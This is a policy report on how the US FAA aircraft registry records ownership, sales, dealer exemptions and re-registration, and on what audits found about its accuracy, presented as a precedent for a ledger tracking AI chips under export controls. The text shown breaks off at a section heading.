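# US aircraft registration and ownership records as a precedent for tracking AI chips

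## What the aircraft registry is and why it bears on AI chips

The US aircraft registry is the federal government's central record of who owns each US civil aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, runs it from Oklahoma City. An owner must register an aircraft before anyone may fly it, and anyone who later buys it must file new papers. The registry covers airliners, business jets, helicopters, gliders, balloons and home-built two-seaters. It excludes military aircraft, and drones under 55 pounds have a separate registry.

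The registry held 294,221 aircraft in 2018, more than any other civil aviation registry in the world, according to *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The total was nearly the same in January 2024, when the master file contained 293,465, according to FAA's *Methodology for the 2023 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey*. Websites that repackage the FAA's data show somewhat higher numbers. TailNumberLookup's *FAA Aircraft Registry*, for instance, gives an undated count of 310,653, so the total is best given as roughly 300,000.

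The registry also includes aircraft that are not in service. FAA statisticians draw the sample for their yearly survey of flying activity from the registry after removing airliners, drones, wrecks, museum pieces, aircraft with lapsed registrations and aircraft that have been listed as "sale reported" or "registration pending" for more than a year. That left 274,666 aircraft for the 2023 survey. Many of the removals have nothing to do with bad records (airliners, for example, are outside the survey's scope), but the statisticians still call the registry "an imperfect representation" of the fleet they want to measure.

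Most of the aircraft in that fleet are small. About 65 percent of those that remained were piston-engined airplanes, and only 6 percent were jets. According to GAO, individuals accounted for 47 percent of all registrations in 2018, corporations for 22 percent and limited liability companies for 19 percent. The typical registrant is therefore a private person with a light airplane, and the FAA has built its procedures around that person. Registration costs $5. In the 2024 fiscal year the FAA received 74,431 registration applications and 95,727 documents as evidence of ownership, according to its *Supporting Statement A*, which justifies the registration forms to the White House budget office. The agency estimates that each document takes about half an hour of an examiner's time, which is enough to check that the papers are in order but probably not to investigate the person who sent them.

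### What the record is for

An international treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation, requires every aircraft that flies between countries to carry marks showing its nationality and registration, so that an inspector abroad can tell which government oversees it. On a US aircraft the mark is the N-number, a string beginning with the letter N that the owner paints on the outside. The manufacturer assigns a separate serial number.

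The FAA itself needs owners' names and addresses for safety reasons. When engineers discover a dangerous defect in an aircraft model, the agency must reach everyone who owns one, which it does through notices called airworthiness directives. After an accident or a reckless flight, inspectors need to find someone to question. FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists these uses alongside national defense, accident investigation and help to law enforcement.

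The record also supports aircraft sales and lending. A bank that lends against an aircraft files its security interest, meaning its claim on the aircraft if the borrower stops paying, and a prospective buyer searches the file for such claims before paying. Clerks stamp the time on incoming papers because it can matter which creditor filed first. Buyers and banks can lose money if the title papers are wrong, so they have reason to check them without being paid to. But their interest is limited to good title, and a bank that already knows its borrower gains little from a public entry naming the person behind the borrower's company.

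FAA's *About Aircraft Records* describes the resulting file as having three parts: the registered owner, the recorded security interests and the aircraft's airworthiness. Separate "ancillary files" hold supporting papers such as trust agreements. The public can request the records or download the main database, which the agency refreshes every night, according to its *Releasable Aircraft Database Download*. Regular users of the records include the National Transportation Safety Board, which needs the number of aircraft to calculate accident rates, and foreign aviation authorities, which ask about ownership when an aircraft enters or leaves their own registers. Drug Enforcement Administration agents look up the owners of suspicious airplanes, and historians trace old ones.

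There is some dispute about how far the police belong on that list. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) and three allied groups wrote to the FAA in July 2026 asking it to disclose less. In AOPA's *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2026), they argue that the registry exists for safety, title, security interests and orderly airspace, and "was not created to serve as a database for other uses". They object mainly to strangers combining registry data with live flight tracking to follow particular owners, a concern Congress has already partly addressed. Since late March 2025, private owners have been able to ask the FAA to keep their names and addresses off its websites, according to *FAA Requests Feedback on Removal of Aircraft Registration Information from Public Dissemination* (2025), an alert from the airport executives' association, AAAE.

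The letter's argument is weaker when applied to investigators. Congress declared in 1988 that helping to enforce the drug laws was FAA policy, and the agency must run the registry to serve drug investigators as well as buyers and sellers. Still, the groups have a point about the registry's design. Congress added the duty to help enforce drug laws to a system whose forms and fees served title and safety, and much of the trouble that auditors later found comes from using the same paperwork for both purposes.

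### Three answers to "whose plane is it?"

Suppose a businessman who lives abroad and has no US citizenship or residence permit buys a business jet and wants it on the US register. He cannot register it in his own name. A bank in Utah agrees to act as trustee, so it takes legal title and registers the jet, while he keeps the economic benefit. He then hires a charter firm in Florida, which supplies the pilots and sells flights to paying customers.

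The bank is the *registered owner*, the person or entity that the registry lists as holding legal title, so anyone who looks up the N-number will find the bank's name. The businessman is the *beneficial owner*, the natural person who ultimately owns and controls the jet, regardless of whom the registry lists. The charter firm is the *operator* because it uses the aircraft.

This arrangement can be lawful, and trustees are common in the registry. FAA data showed 11,364 trusts in June 2019. FAA entries from March 2025 list "BANK OF UTAH TRUSTEE", with a street address in Salt Lake City, as the owner of two helicopters. The entries show who holds title and a mailing address, but not for whom the bank holds the helicopters or who flies them. These distinctions hardly matter for a weekend pilot with a two-seater, because the registered owner, beneficial owner and operator are all the same person.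 They matter most for expensive aircraft with international owners, which sanctions and money-laundering investigators are also most likely to ask about.

The FAA deliberately leaves operators out of the registry, which GAO calls an "owner registry". Instead, the agency requires the registered owner to keep current information about who operates the aircraft, where, and for what kind of flying. It expects certain owners to provide such details within five business days of a request. An inspector can therefore look up the owner by N-number and ask who operates the aircraft, provided that the owner keeps track and is willing to reply.

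For charter flights, the FAA has a second way to identify the operator. It publishes a list of charter companies with the registration and serial numbers of the aircraft they operate, which passengers can use to check a flight (Gollan, 2025, *FAA updates Part 135 charter operators, aircraft as of July 1, 2025*). The agency's statisticians similarly merge a database of operators with the registry by N-number. Both methods name the charter firm, but neither would identify the foreign businessman in the example. They work because two separate records share an identifier for the same physical object.

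### From aircraft to accelerators

A *custody record* lists everyone who has held an item, in order, from manufacture to scrapping. The FAA's file on an aircraft comes fairly close to this. The agency keeps registration records permanently, even for aircraft no longer on the register, so a researcher can often trace an aircraft through decades of sales.

The registry records an aircraft's ownership history, but a lessee or charter firm may have the aircraft for years without appearing as its owner. A dealer's certificate also allows demonstration and test flights without a standard registration for each aircraft in stock. There were 9,864 such certificates in 2018. The exemption is sensible because a dealer may own an aircraft only briefly, but it means that aircraft on their way to a buyer face lighter registration requirements than those already delivered.

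An *ownership ledger* is a central record of who owns each registered item, and some researchers have proposed one for AI accelerators. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built to train and run AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centers. In the simplest version, the manufacturer would register each chip by serial number, the first buyer would become its registered owner, and buyers and sellers would report each later sale until the chip was scrapped. An official could then look up a chip's owner by its serial number or count the chips registered to a particular owner. The FAA and GAO wrote only about aircraft, so any lesson for a chip ledger is an inference from their evidence.

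The motive for tracking AI chips is that resale can undermine export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export the most capable accelerators to China, under rules it has revised several times. A license covers a particular transaction, but the chip can be resold afterwards. The first customer can sell it to a broker, who can sell it to a company in a third country, which can ship it somewhere the original exporter could not lawfully have sent it. Each seller presumably knows the next buyer, or at least a name for the next buyer, but the Commerce Department, which issues the licenses, has no automatic way of learning those names. A registry would provide them if people filed on time and truthfully. It would still record only owners, and many users could be missing from it because companies routinely rent computing power on chips that belong to somebody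 else.

### What the evidence has to answer

The aircraft registry is a useful test of how much a government can learn about who holds a valuable, movable item from paperwork that owners file, because it has run for decades on a large scale and mostly on trust. GAO found that the FAA generally relied on *self-certification*, meaning that it accepted an applicant's signed statement of eligibility without an independent check.

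The rules are the natural starting point because the statutes, regulations and forms establish what an owner has to file, and so what the record would contain if everybody complied. Even then, the record would lack some information, such as who operates the aircraft. The rules don't show how many owners comply.

That requires audits, particularly data matching, in which an auditor compares registry entries with a list compiled by someone else. GAO checked registered addresses against Postal Service data and names against the Treasury Department's sanctions lists. Matching can cover the whole registry at once and is good at catching stale or impossible entries, but it is much worse at catching a careful liar, since a false name at a genuine address may pass. It also produces only leads, and GAO warned that the five risk indicators it searched for "do not prove fraud".

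Trusts and layered companies require a different sort of evidence, because a registry entry can be accurate and still omit the person an investigator wants to find. Matching the entry against postal data doesn't help, because the trustee's address is real. The useful evidence is what the law requires each party to disclose and to whom, and whether the FAA collects that information in a form anyone can search.

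Court files and investigations show details that statistics cannot, including how people deceived the registry and how they were caught. However, they omit schemes that nobody discovered, and published case studies cover only a selection of the rest. GAO started with more than 1,200 publications and reports and selected six case studies, which it said do not represent the registry as a whole. Case studies can show that a method of deception works, but not how often people use it.

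The reforms are the closest thing to an experiment, because they changed the rules while the aircraft and many of the owners stayed the same. The FAA made periodic renewal compulsory in 2010. GAO issued 15 recommendations in 2020, and the FAA agreed to all of them, but GAO still listed the one on verifying applicants' eligibility and information as open in December 2025. A new electronic system is to become the legal repository for all registration records, with full operation planned for fall 2026, according to the Department of Transportation's *Civil Aviation Registration Electronic Services (CARES)*. These delays also show anyone designing a chip ledger how long it can take to add identity checks to a registry that began without them.

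## How a sale enters the record

The sale of a used airplane is a private deal, and the FAA learns of it only when someone sends in paperwork. FAA's *14 CFR Part 47* (2024), the federal regulations on aircraft registration, requires the seller to report that the old registration has ended and the buyer to apply for a new one. Two rules that the agency issued in January 2025 let people do most of this electronically but did not change the deadlines.

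### From seller to buyer

Suppose a man in Ohio sells his four-seat Cessna to a woman in Kansas on March 2. He signs a bill of sale, for which the FAA has a standard form. She fills in a registration application, certifies on it that she is a US citizen, and sends both documents to the FAA in Oklahoma City with the $5 fee. The aircraft keeps its N-number, which must appear on both documents.

When ownership passes, the seller's registration certificate stops being effective, and the seller has 21 days to notify the FAA. A seller with a paper certificate completes the back and returns it. If the certificate was issued electronically, the seller can instead email the FAA the reason it is no longer effective, according to FAA's *Electronic Issuance of Aircraft Registration and Dealer Certificates* (2025). The FAA once proposed giving sellers five days to notify the registry, as part of a package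 meant to help police enforce the drug laws. The package would also have required applicants to print or type their names beside their signatures. Today's rules include the printed name but not the five-day deadline.

The buyer has no comparable deadline, but she has a reason to hurry because she may not fly the airplane until she has applied. Once she has sent in the application, the bill of sale and the fee, she can carry a second copy of the application on board as temporary authority to fly. This authority is valid only inside the United States and lasts until her certificate arrives or the FAA turns her down. To stop an aircraft from flying on temporary papers indefinitely, the rules grant no temporary authority for an application that the FAA receives more than 12 months after the first application that followed the last registered owner's sale.

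The rules on temporary authority used to be stricter. In the version published by the FAA (2013), it ran out 90 days after the applicant signed. That limit would cause trouble whenever the agency fell behind, and AVweb's *FAA Fast Tracks Electronic Registrations* reports that AOPA put the backlog at more than six months in 2022. With a backlog that long, a sale that both sides reported the day it happened could still take months to become a completed registration. The registry has to process documents in the order they arrive, although an owner who is about to fly abroad can ask for priority by declaring the date and destination of the flight, as FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes.

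Before issuing the new certificate, an examiner checks the chain of title. Because the Cessna was last registered in the United States, the bill of sale must run from the last registered owner to the applicant. If the Ohio man had instead sold the airplane to a friend who never registered it, and the friend had sold it to the woman in Kansas, she would have to supply both bills of sale, and the friend's ownership would enter the file late. This is probably the system's best feature for anyone who wants a custody record, because a buyer who applies must document any missing owners. The gap remains in the file, however, until a later buyer applies.

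The FAA also provides for transfers that aren't ordinary sales. A lender that has seized an aircraft files a certificate of repossession, the buyer at a foreclosure sale files a bill of sale signed by the sheriff or auctioneer, and an executor files the court papers granting authority over the estate. An applicant who can't produce the usual evidence "for good reason" may submit an affidavit explaining why, along with any other available proof.

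In its December 2025 notice, the FAA asked for approval of a new affidavit of ownership for unmanned aircraft because most of their owners don't have the evidence that the rules require. Such affidavits may therefore become routine for drones, rather than an exception. People who buy expensive airplanes expect to sign title documents, but buyers of smaller goods get a receipt and often lose it. This suggests that owners of AI chips sold in bulk or inside second-hand servers could also lack proof of ownership, unless a ledger made the transfer document part of the sale from the start.

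When the examiner is satisfied, the FAA issues a certificate in the buyer's name. The registration date is the day the agency decides that the papers meet the rules, which may be long after the sale. The FAA (2023) extended the certificate's term from three years to seven.

These are the main time limits for keeping the record current:

| Event | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sells the aircraft | Seller | Notify the FAA within 21 days |
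| Owner changes mailing address | Registered owner | Notify within 30 days |
| Owner dies | Executor, administrator or heir | Notify within 60 days |
| Owner scraps the aircraft | Registered owner | Notify within 21 days |
| Aircraft goes onto a foreign register | Former owner | Notify within 21 days |
| FAA learns of a sale but gets no application | FAA | Cancels the N-number after six months |
| New owner applies but does not meet the requirements | FAA | Cancels the N-number after 12 months |

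The six-month cancellation shows why reports from both the seller and the buyer are useful. If only the Ohio seller writes, the FAA knows that his name is out of date, and the six-month period begins. If only the Kansas buyer writes, her application and bill of sale contain what the agency needs. If neither writes, the registry keeps listing the seller until his certificate expires, which could be nearly seven years later. The buyer would be flying illegally in the meantime, but an examiner in Oklahoma City could not tell that from the file.

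A chip ledger could also collect reports from both the seller and the buyer. But it would need another incentive for buyers to report, because a chip will run without being registered.

### Registration and title are separate

The same office has two legal functions and often uses the same document for both. It *registers* aircraft, which gives them US nationality and allows them to fly (49 U.S.C. §§ 44101–44103). It also *records* documents that affect title, such as bills of sale and lenders' security agreements (49 U.S.C. §§ 44107–44108). The woman's bill of sale supports her application for registration and also goes on file as evidence that she bought the Cessna. The FAA receives roughly 25,000 documents a year for recording, in addition to registration applications (FAA 2025).

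By statute, an aircraft's registration is not evidence of ownership in a legal dispute over who owns it. The FAA issues the certificate to the person who "appears to be the owner" from the papers, and it expressly declines to vouch for that person's title. The FAA's definition of "owner" also includes a buyer who has possession under a conditional sale contract and may still be paying for the aircraft.

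Until somebody files a bill of sale for recording, it is valid only against the seller, the seller's heirs and anyone who actually knows about the sale. A buyer who doesn't file can therefore lose the aircraft to someone who didn't know about the sale.

The buyers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Philko Aviation, Inc. v. Shacket* (1983) faced this risk. In April 1978 the Shackets bought a new airplane in Illinois from a company run by Roger Smith. They paid in full and took the airplane away. Smith gave them photocopies of the bills of sale, kept the originals, and promised to "take care of the paperwork". He then sold the same airplane to Philko Aviation, saying it was in Michigan having electronic equipment installed. Philko and its bank examined the original bills of sale and searched the FAA's records. Philko received the title documents, and the bank later filed them.

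Two lower courts ruled that the Shackets owned the airplane because Illinois law didn't require a written document once a buyer had paid and taken delivery. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that federal law overrides such state rules. Every transfer must have a written instrument, and that instrument must be recorded before the transfer can affect the rights of innocent third parties. The Court reasoned that if possession were enough, a buyer would have "absolutely no need or incentive" to record, and the "central clearing house" for aircraft titles that Congress had wanted in 1938 would be incomplete.

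The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, where Philko would still lose its claim to the airplane if it had actually known about the first sale or if its own purchase was defective under state law. They also left open what happens to a buyer who tries diligently to file but fails through no fault of his own. Filing first doesn't guarantee priority, because state law ranks the competing claims. But an unrecorded claim generally can't be ranked against the claims of people who didn't know of it.

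According to the opinion, Philko's search had not shown that Smith's company owned the airplane or ever had, so the buyer and the bank were relying on the bills of sale more than on the registry. The Court also acknowledged that the delay between mailing a document and recording it could mislead a careful buyer. An owner might grant a lender a claim on Monday and sell the aircraft on Tuesday, and the buyer's search would not show the claim even if the lender had mailed its documents immediately.

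Still, the rule gives buyers and lenders a strong private reason to file. The FAA's *Cape Town Treaty Implementation* (2005) also made the US registry the authorized entry point to an international registry of claims on certain aircraft and engines, so a bank financing a jet can record its claim where foreign creditors will look.

The incentive to record a sale has limits. The Shackets had as much to lose as anyone, yet they left the filing to the seller. Recording would protect a trafficker only against rival buyers, and one who needs an airplane for a few flights presumably worries more about the police.

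The *Philko* incentive also depends on public access to the records. An FAA legal opinion notes that courts treat a recorded document as notice to everyone of its contents, and concludes that nobody can be bound by records he has no right to inspect. A chip ledger built for export control might well be confidential. It could still help investigators, but it would be hard to use it to defeat the claim of a later buyer who had no way to look the chip up. To create the *Philko* incentive, the ledger's designers would probably have to let prospective buyers and lenders check at least whether a given serial number had a registered owner and whether there were any claims against the chip.

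### What the examiner checks

An FAA examiner mostly compares documents with one another, looking for discrepancies. The form must be complete, the applicant's name and signature must match throughout, and the signature must have a legible printed name with it. The examiner also makes sure that the applicant has signed the certification of eligibility and checks whether the earlier bills of sale form a consistent chain.

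The FAA rejects 16,116 applications a year, or roughly one in five. It doesn't break down the reasons, but many rejections were probably about the form of the paperwork. Before the 2025 changes, the agency turned away uploaded copies of ink-signed documents because they weren't originals, and it expected the new rules to reduce rejections. The high rejection rate therefore isn't evidence that examiners are catching dishonest applicants. Applicants can generally correct the problem and try again, and officials told GAO that resubmissions get the same scrutiny as first attempts.

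The FAA relied on self-certification even for an applicant's name and address. Officials said that they accepted both as true and didn't try to detect intentional fraud at that stage. They didn't ask individuals for a date of birth or a driver's license number, or companies for a taxpayer number or state of incorporation. The agency already held some personal information about pilots in a separate registry but didn't use it to check people who registered aircraft.

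An aircraft owner whose mailing address is a post office box or mail drop must also give the FAA a physical location. GAO found that the FAA didn't verify these locations and accepted some applications without one.

Control of a company is even harder to verify. For a corporation to register as a US citizen, its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers must be US citizens. US citizens must also hold at least 75 percent of the voting interest and have "actual control". An examiner can count directors on a list, but actual control may depend on side agreements, debts or family ties that don't appear on any form. The FAA generally didn't request even the certificate of incorporation from a corporation claiming US citizenship. Its lawyers did examine more complicated arrangements, such as trusts and companies owned by other companies, and occasionally contacted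 a state office to confirm that a company existed, though this wouldn't establish who ran it.

The chain-of-title check is more useful than the other checks because a false applicant has to produce a bill of sale that fits the records already on file. But those records are public, so a forger can look up the last registered owner and name them as the seller. GAO described an aircraft broker who submitted applications and bills of sale with forged signatures for more than 20 aircraft he didn't own, and the FAA accepted them. An examiner can fairly easily notice that a bill of sale is missing from the chain, but would need to contact the supposed seller to detect a forged one.

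In 1988, Congress told the FAA to require driver's license numbers from individuals and tax numbers from companies. The agency proposed a rule in 1990 but abandoned it in 2005. It argued that the requirement would burden owners, that law enforcement didn't need the numbers, and that holding them would force it to restrict access to records that buyers and lenders rely on. The last argument had some force when each file was a bundle of documents open to anyone. It is weaker now because a modern database can show title information to the public and identity information only to investigators. FAA officials told GAO that their new system should be able to do this.

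Officials also argued that the statute directs the FAA to register an aircraft that meets the eligibility requirements and doesn't require the agency to verify what applicants write. They agreed that they had the authority to collect information for verification, but said they lacked the tools and resources. GAO replied that the agency can't know whether an applicant is eligible if it never checks the information on which eligibility depends. GAO's argument is stronger, at least where the applicant has a motive to lie.

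The system relies on punishing false filings rather than checking information beforehand. Anyone who knowingly and willfully files false information with the FAA may face criminal penalties under 18 U.S.C. 1001 and 49 U.S.C. 46306(b)(4), and the agency can revoke the registration.

### Aircraft in a dealer's hands

A dealer's certificate, which exempts a dealer from registering each aircraft in stock, costs $10 and lasts a year.

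On paper, the dealer exemption is limited. Before flying an aircraft under a dealer's certificate, a dealer who isn't its manufacturer must send the FAA evidence of ownership, normally the bill of sale. The dealer's purchase should then appear among the title documents even though the dealer never registers the aircraft individually. The certificate covers only required flight tests and flights connected with a sale. These flights must take place within the United States unless the dealer is delivering an aircraft to a foreign buyer, and a prospective buyer may fly a demonstration only under the dealer's direct supervision.

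Identification is looser because the agency gives dealers and manufacturers temporary registration numbers that they can move from one aircraft to another, provided two aircraft never fly under the same number at once. When a dealer uses one for a delivery flight abroad, the dealer has to note which aircraft carried it and keep the note for at least a year after removing the number. Since the note stays with the dealer, an investigator who saw only the number would have to ask the dealer which aircraft it was.

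This system relies on dealers being honest. An applicant for a dealer's certificate must be a US citizen with an established place of business in the country and must be "substantially engaged" in making or selling aircraft. GAO found that the FAA didn't verify applicants' identities or business activity, or look for relevant past violations. The FAA also didn't enforce the limit on flying abroad, and its regulations included no way to ensure that dealers remained eligible. The broker with the forged bills of sale held a dealer's certificate and renewed it during his scheme.

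FAA agents who work with the police told GAO that they had also caught dealers acting as *nominees*, registering aircraft under a dealer's certificate on behalf of foreign entities that couldn't register them directly. The agents gave no figures, and GAO did not estimate how many dealers were misusing their certificates, so this evidence doesn't show how common the practice is. The weakness is still important for chips, because controlled chips may be diverted through resellers. Distributors and server makers handle accelerators by the thousand and would have a good case for a similar exemption. Exempting them from registering each chip in stock would be easier to defend if they still reported the serial numbers of all chips entering and leaving their inventory.

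### Leaving the register

An aircraft's registration ends if the owner scraps the aircraft, registers it in another country, loses US citizenship or lets the certificate expire, or if the FAA revokes the certificate. It also ends 30 days after the owner's death.

Exports have the most careful procedure. The owner must ask the FAA in writing to cancel the registration, giving the aircraft's make, model, serial number and destination country. The owner must also provide evidence or a certification, depending on the type of claim, that creditors have been paid or have agreed to the export. A lender can also file an irrevocable authorization, after which the FAA will cancel the registration only at the authorized party's request. After cancelling it, the FAA notifies the destination country.

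Someone who imports an aircraft and wants to register it in the US must show that its foreign registration has ended, for example with a statement from the official in charge of that country's registry. A US registration is invalid if the aircraft was still on a foreign register when the FAA registered it. Each government therefore has a reason to ask the other about the same serial number, and an aircraft that moves openly between registers has records in both. The procedure doesn't help when an owner flies an aircraft out of the country and never asks to cancel its registration. It also requires a registry in the destination country. If a chip were exported to a country without one, the US record would show where the chip went but not what happened to it afterward.

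Scrapping is much less formal. The owner has 21 days to tell the FAA and give the reason, but the rule doesn't require a scrapyard receipt or any other independent proof. In a sale, the buyer wants to fly and the lender wants security, and in an export, a foreign registry is waiting for confirmation. When an airplane is scrapped, nobody else has much reason to correct the record, and the former owner gains almost nothing by reporting it. If he doesn't report it, the FAA may keep listing the airplane until the certificate expires.

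## What audits and data matching found in the records

Until October 2010, US aircraft registrations did not expire, so an incorrect record could stay wrong indefinitely if nobody corrected it. That year, the FAA estimated that about 119,000 of the 357,000 aircraft on the register, or one in three, had "questionable registration", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

Most inaccurate records had ordinary causes. FAA's *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the rule that introduced expiry dates, attributed them to unreported sales, deaths, scrappings and changes of address. The Associated Press also mentioned missing forms. About 17,000 aircraft had been in "sale reported" status for more than six months, meaning the FAA knew about the sale but had no application from a buyer.

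"Questionable" covers any record that the FAA couldn't rely on, and few of these may have involved anyone hiding. The agency estimated that only 241,000 of the 357,000 aircraft were active. The remaining 116,000 nearly match the number of questionable records. The two groups may not be the same aircraft, but the similarity suggests that much of the problem was inactive airplanes whose owners had stopped writing to the agency.

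Bad records had led police to raid the wrong airplane, and drug traffickers had flown under phony US registration numbers. The FAA was working with the Transportation Security Administration on a display that combined registration data with radar to show the registration status of every aircraft flying on a filed flight plan. The FAA worried that criminals could get past such systems by using another aircraft's number. A number with an outdated record would presumably work well for this, because the listed owner may have died or sold the aircraft years ago and is unlikely to notice.

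### Why owners' reports had not kept the register current

The FAA had already tried asking owners for updates. From March 1970 to January 1978, every owner had to file an annual report. From April 1980, the agency asked for a report whenever an aircraft's file went three years without certain kinds of activity. In both periods it could revoke the registration of an owner who didn't reply, but many forms came back undeliverable and many owners never answered.

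Revoking a registration didn't remove the aircraft's entry from the FAA's database. Revocation orders often came back undeliverable, and a new owner might be flying the aircraft without having registered it. If the FAA reassigned the N-number, two aircraft could end up flying under the same number, so it kept the old entry.

The FAA also had no effective way of dealing with missing replies to the three-yearly report, so its instructions told owners not to bother returning the form if nothing had changed. An unreturned form could therefore mean either that nothing had changed or that the owner had died, moved or sold the aircraft.

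In 2008, some commenters on the FAA's plans wanted it to keep this program and enforce it with fines and cancellations. The agency replied that it already had those powers, and decided instead to make every registration expire.

### What re-registration removed

Starting in October 2010, the FAA ended all existing registrations in stages over about three years. Owners who wanted to keep an aircraft on the register had to register it again and then renew every three years. The important change was that if an owner did nothing, the registration expired and the FAA could cancel the N-number, whereas previously the entry had stayed on the register.

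The FAA mailed owners a first notice about six months before their registration expired and a second two months before, when the three-month filing window closed. Owners with nothing to change could file online using a passcode from the notice, but those with corrections had to send a paper form for an examiner to review. After a registration expired, the FAA waited 30 days, wrote to the owner if it had a good address, allowed another 60 days, and put the file in a queue for cancellation. It then kept the N-number out of use for five years, partly because the aircraft might still be flying.

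The register shrank from 359,942 aircraft at the end of September 2010 to 342,937 in December 2012, according to Flying's *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear*. The article put the expected total fall at about 15 percent once the FAA had processed all the expired records. AVweb's *Where Have All the Homebuilts Gone?* puts the reduction at 21 percent. The percentage depends on the dates chosen. GAO's count for 2018 was 294,221 aircraft, which is 18 percent below the September 2010 figure, even though new aircraft had been registered in the meantime.

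The number of home-built aircraft on the FAA's register rose to just over 33,000 by the end of 2011, then fell below 28,000 by the end of 2013. AVweb found that the number of homebuilts in use hadn't changed. If so, the FAA had mostly deleted aircraft that existed only on paper, as it intended.

FAA officials told GAO that renewal also prompted owners to report old sales, scrappings and exports, and prompted buyers to register. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from finding the right owner and how much from deleting the record. That distinction matters for a custody record. An aircraft that drops off the register can't lawfully fly, so deletion at least gives an inspector who later finds it a reason to ask questions. But a chip would keep running after its owner ignored a renewal notice, and it might be the one export-control officials wanted to find. A chip ledger would do better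 to mark it as unaccounted for than to delete its record.

### What re-registration could not detect

Re-registration tested whether someone would answer a letter from the FAA. A careless owner or a dead owner's estate could fail, while a trafficker who had registered an airplane through a nominee who could receive mail could pass by paying $5 and confirming that nothing had changed.

*FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety and Security* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA didn't check re-registrations against the original records. GAO later found that the FAA also didn't review individuals' eligibility again at renewal if they certified that nothing had changed since the initial registration.

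The FAA also rejected a suggestion from several commenters that an aircraft's registration be checked during its annual safety inspection. The agency answered that only the owner knows enough to confirm the information, and that the owner might not take part in the inspection. That is true of ownership, but a mechanic who has the aircraft in the hangar can confirm that it exists, where it is, and that it carries the serial number on file. A mailed form can't confirm any of this, and neither could a chip ledger that relied entirely on statements from owners.

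### From three years to seven

Before choosing a three-year registration term, the FAA forecast how accurate the register would be under four arrangements. It assumed that each new arrangement would start with a complete re-registration. Its cost estimates cover 20 years, in 2007 dollars, and include owners' time as well as the agency's.

| Arrangement | Forecast error rate | Inaccurate records | Cost over 20 years |
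|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old reports | 36.5% | 132,100 | $8.4 million |
| Renew every seven years | 21.7% | 68,900 | $7.5 million |
| Renew every five years | 12.5% | 37,600 | $13.8 million |
| Renew every three years | 5.7% | 18,800 | $29.9 million |

The FAA concluded that a three-year registration term offered the best balance between cost and accuracy, but twelve years later it adopted a seven-year term. It forecast that the change would leave about 50,000 more records wrong and save $22.4 million over 20 years. That is roughly $450 saved for each additional wrong record, a small amount compared with the price of an airplane.

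In 2018 Congress ordered the FAA to begin changing the registration term to seven years for noncommercial general aviation, which is broadly private flying. The FAA applied the longer term to all aircraft. It wrote in the Federal Register (2022) that it had no list of noncommercial aircraft, and that the same airplane can make a private flight and then a commercial one. It also saw no "quantifiable or monetized benefits" in keeping commercial aircraft on the shorter cycle, although in 2010 it had treated accuracy as the main benefit and quantified it. The FAA received twelve comments. Three were from individuals who proposed other approaches to the term, which the agency ruled outside the scope of the change.

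NBAA (2023) reported that Scott McCreary, a lawyer who chairs a regulatory committee at the National Business Aviation Association, called the longer term "an excellent solution" to the registry's backlog because it would reduce the "churning" of renewal documents. The argument is reasonable, since examiners with fewer renewals have more time to process sales, and the register is also wrong while a sale waits in the queue. The FAA can also now demand a new form before the seven years are up if it finds that an owner's information is inaccurate. But somebody has to notice the error first, which was the main difficulty before 2010.

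GAO warned in 2020 that a longer registration term could reduce the benefits of renewal for data quality. It will take time to see whether that happens, because the FAA also extended certificates that were already valid. Those issued in 2019 expire in 2026, and those issued in 2020 expire in 2027. No certificate in force when the rule took effect in January 2023 would expire before 2026, so the registry went about three years with almost no scheduled renewals. The 21.7 percent figure is a forecast made before the first re-registration started. The FAA may have been too pessimistic about that figure, or too optimistic about the 5.7 percent.

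### The inspector general's audits

The inspector general's staff did most of their 2013 audit while re-registration was under way. They searched the whole file of about 350,000 aircraft and found 130 records, less than 0.04 percent, that shared a make, model and serial number with at least one other aircraft. Still, a serial number is supposed to identify a single aircraft, and the auditors pointed out that a duplicate could delay the FAA in finding the owner after a serious accident. They didn't establish how many duplicates were typing errors and how many, if any, were attempts to give two aircraft one identity.

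The FAA hadn't been looking for duplicates, although a simple search can find them. Department of Transportation policy required it to reassess the integrity of its data twice a year, but it wasn't. It relied on each owner to confirm the aircraft's details.

The FAA only partly agreed when the DOT Office of Inspector General recommended regular checks. It said it already had quality controls and that scheduled reassessments wouldn't improve the data enough "to be worth the investment in resources". The auditors rejected this answer because the FAA hadn't described any such checks. They have the better case, at least on duplicates. A chip ledger could go further at little cost by comparing its entries with manufacturers' lists of the serial numbers they had produced.

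Based on a random sample of 68 aircraft, the same audit found that registrations were incomplete for 54 percent of the 10,292 aircraft that trusts held for foreign owners, mainly because information about the trusts was missing. People often quote the 54 percent figure, but it doesn't cover ordinary airplanes registered to the people who fly them.

The auditors also tested the registry's computers, which hold pilots' records as well as aircraft records. Of the 42 servers, 30 had at least one serious security weakness, and the FAA didn't encrypt the personal information stored on them. FAA officials argued that they weren't responsible for protecting personal details that aircraft owners had volunteered. These findings support the privacy objection to collecting more identity data, such as owners' dates of birth and license numbers. An agency should show that it can keep such data safe before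 collecting it.

Six years later, in May 2019, the inspector general reported on the FAA's plans to replace the system. The audit covered management and public access and gives no new error rate, but it helps explain why errors lasted. According to GAO, the auditors found that the system hadn't had a significant upgrade since 2008, ran on an outdated programming language and suffered intermittent outages. The FAA hadn't settled the cost, schedule or purchasing strategy for a replacement. It also hadn't decided which processes to automate, according to AIN (2019), a trade publication, although the law required it to finish the upgrade by October 2021. Anyone who wanted registry information in real time had to go to the office in Oklahoma City.

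AIN reported that this was the inspector general's fifth audit of the registry since December 2010, and that the results were much the same as in the other four. The repeated findings suggest that by 2019 the FAA knew about the problems but lacked the means to fix them, or perhaps did not make them a priority.

### How GAO compared the registry with other lists

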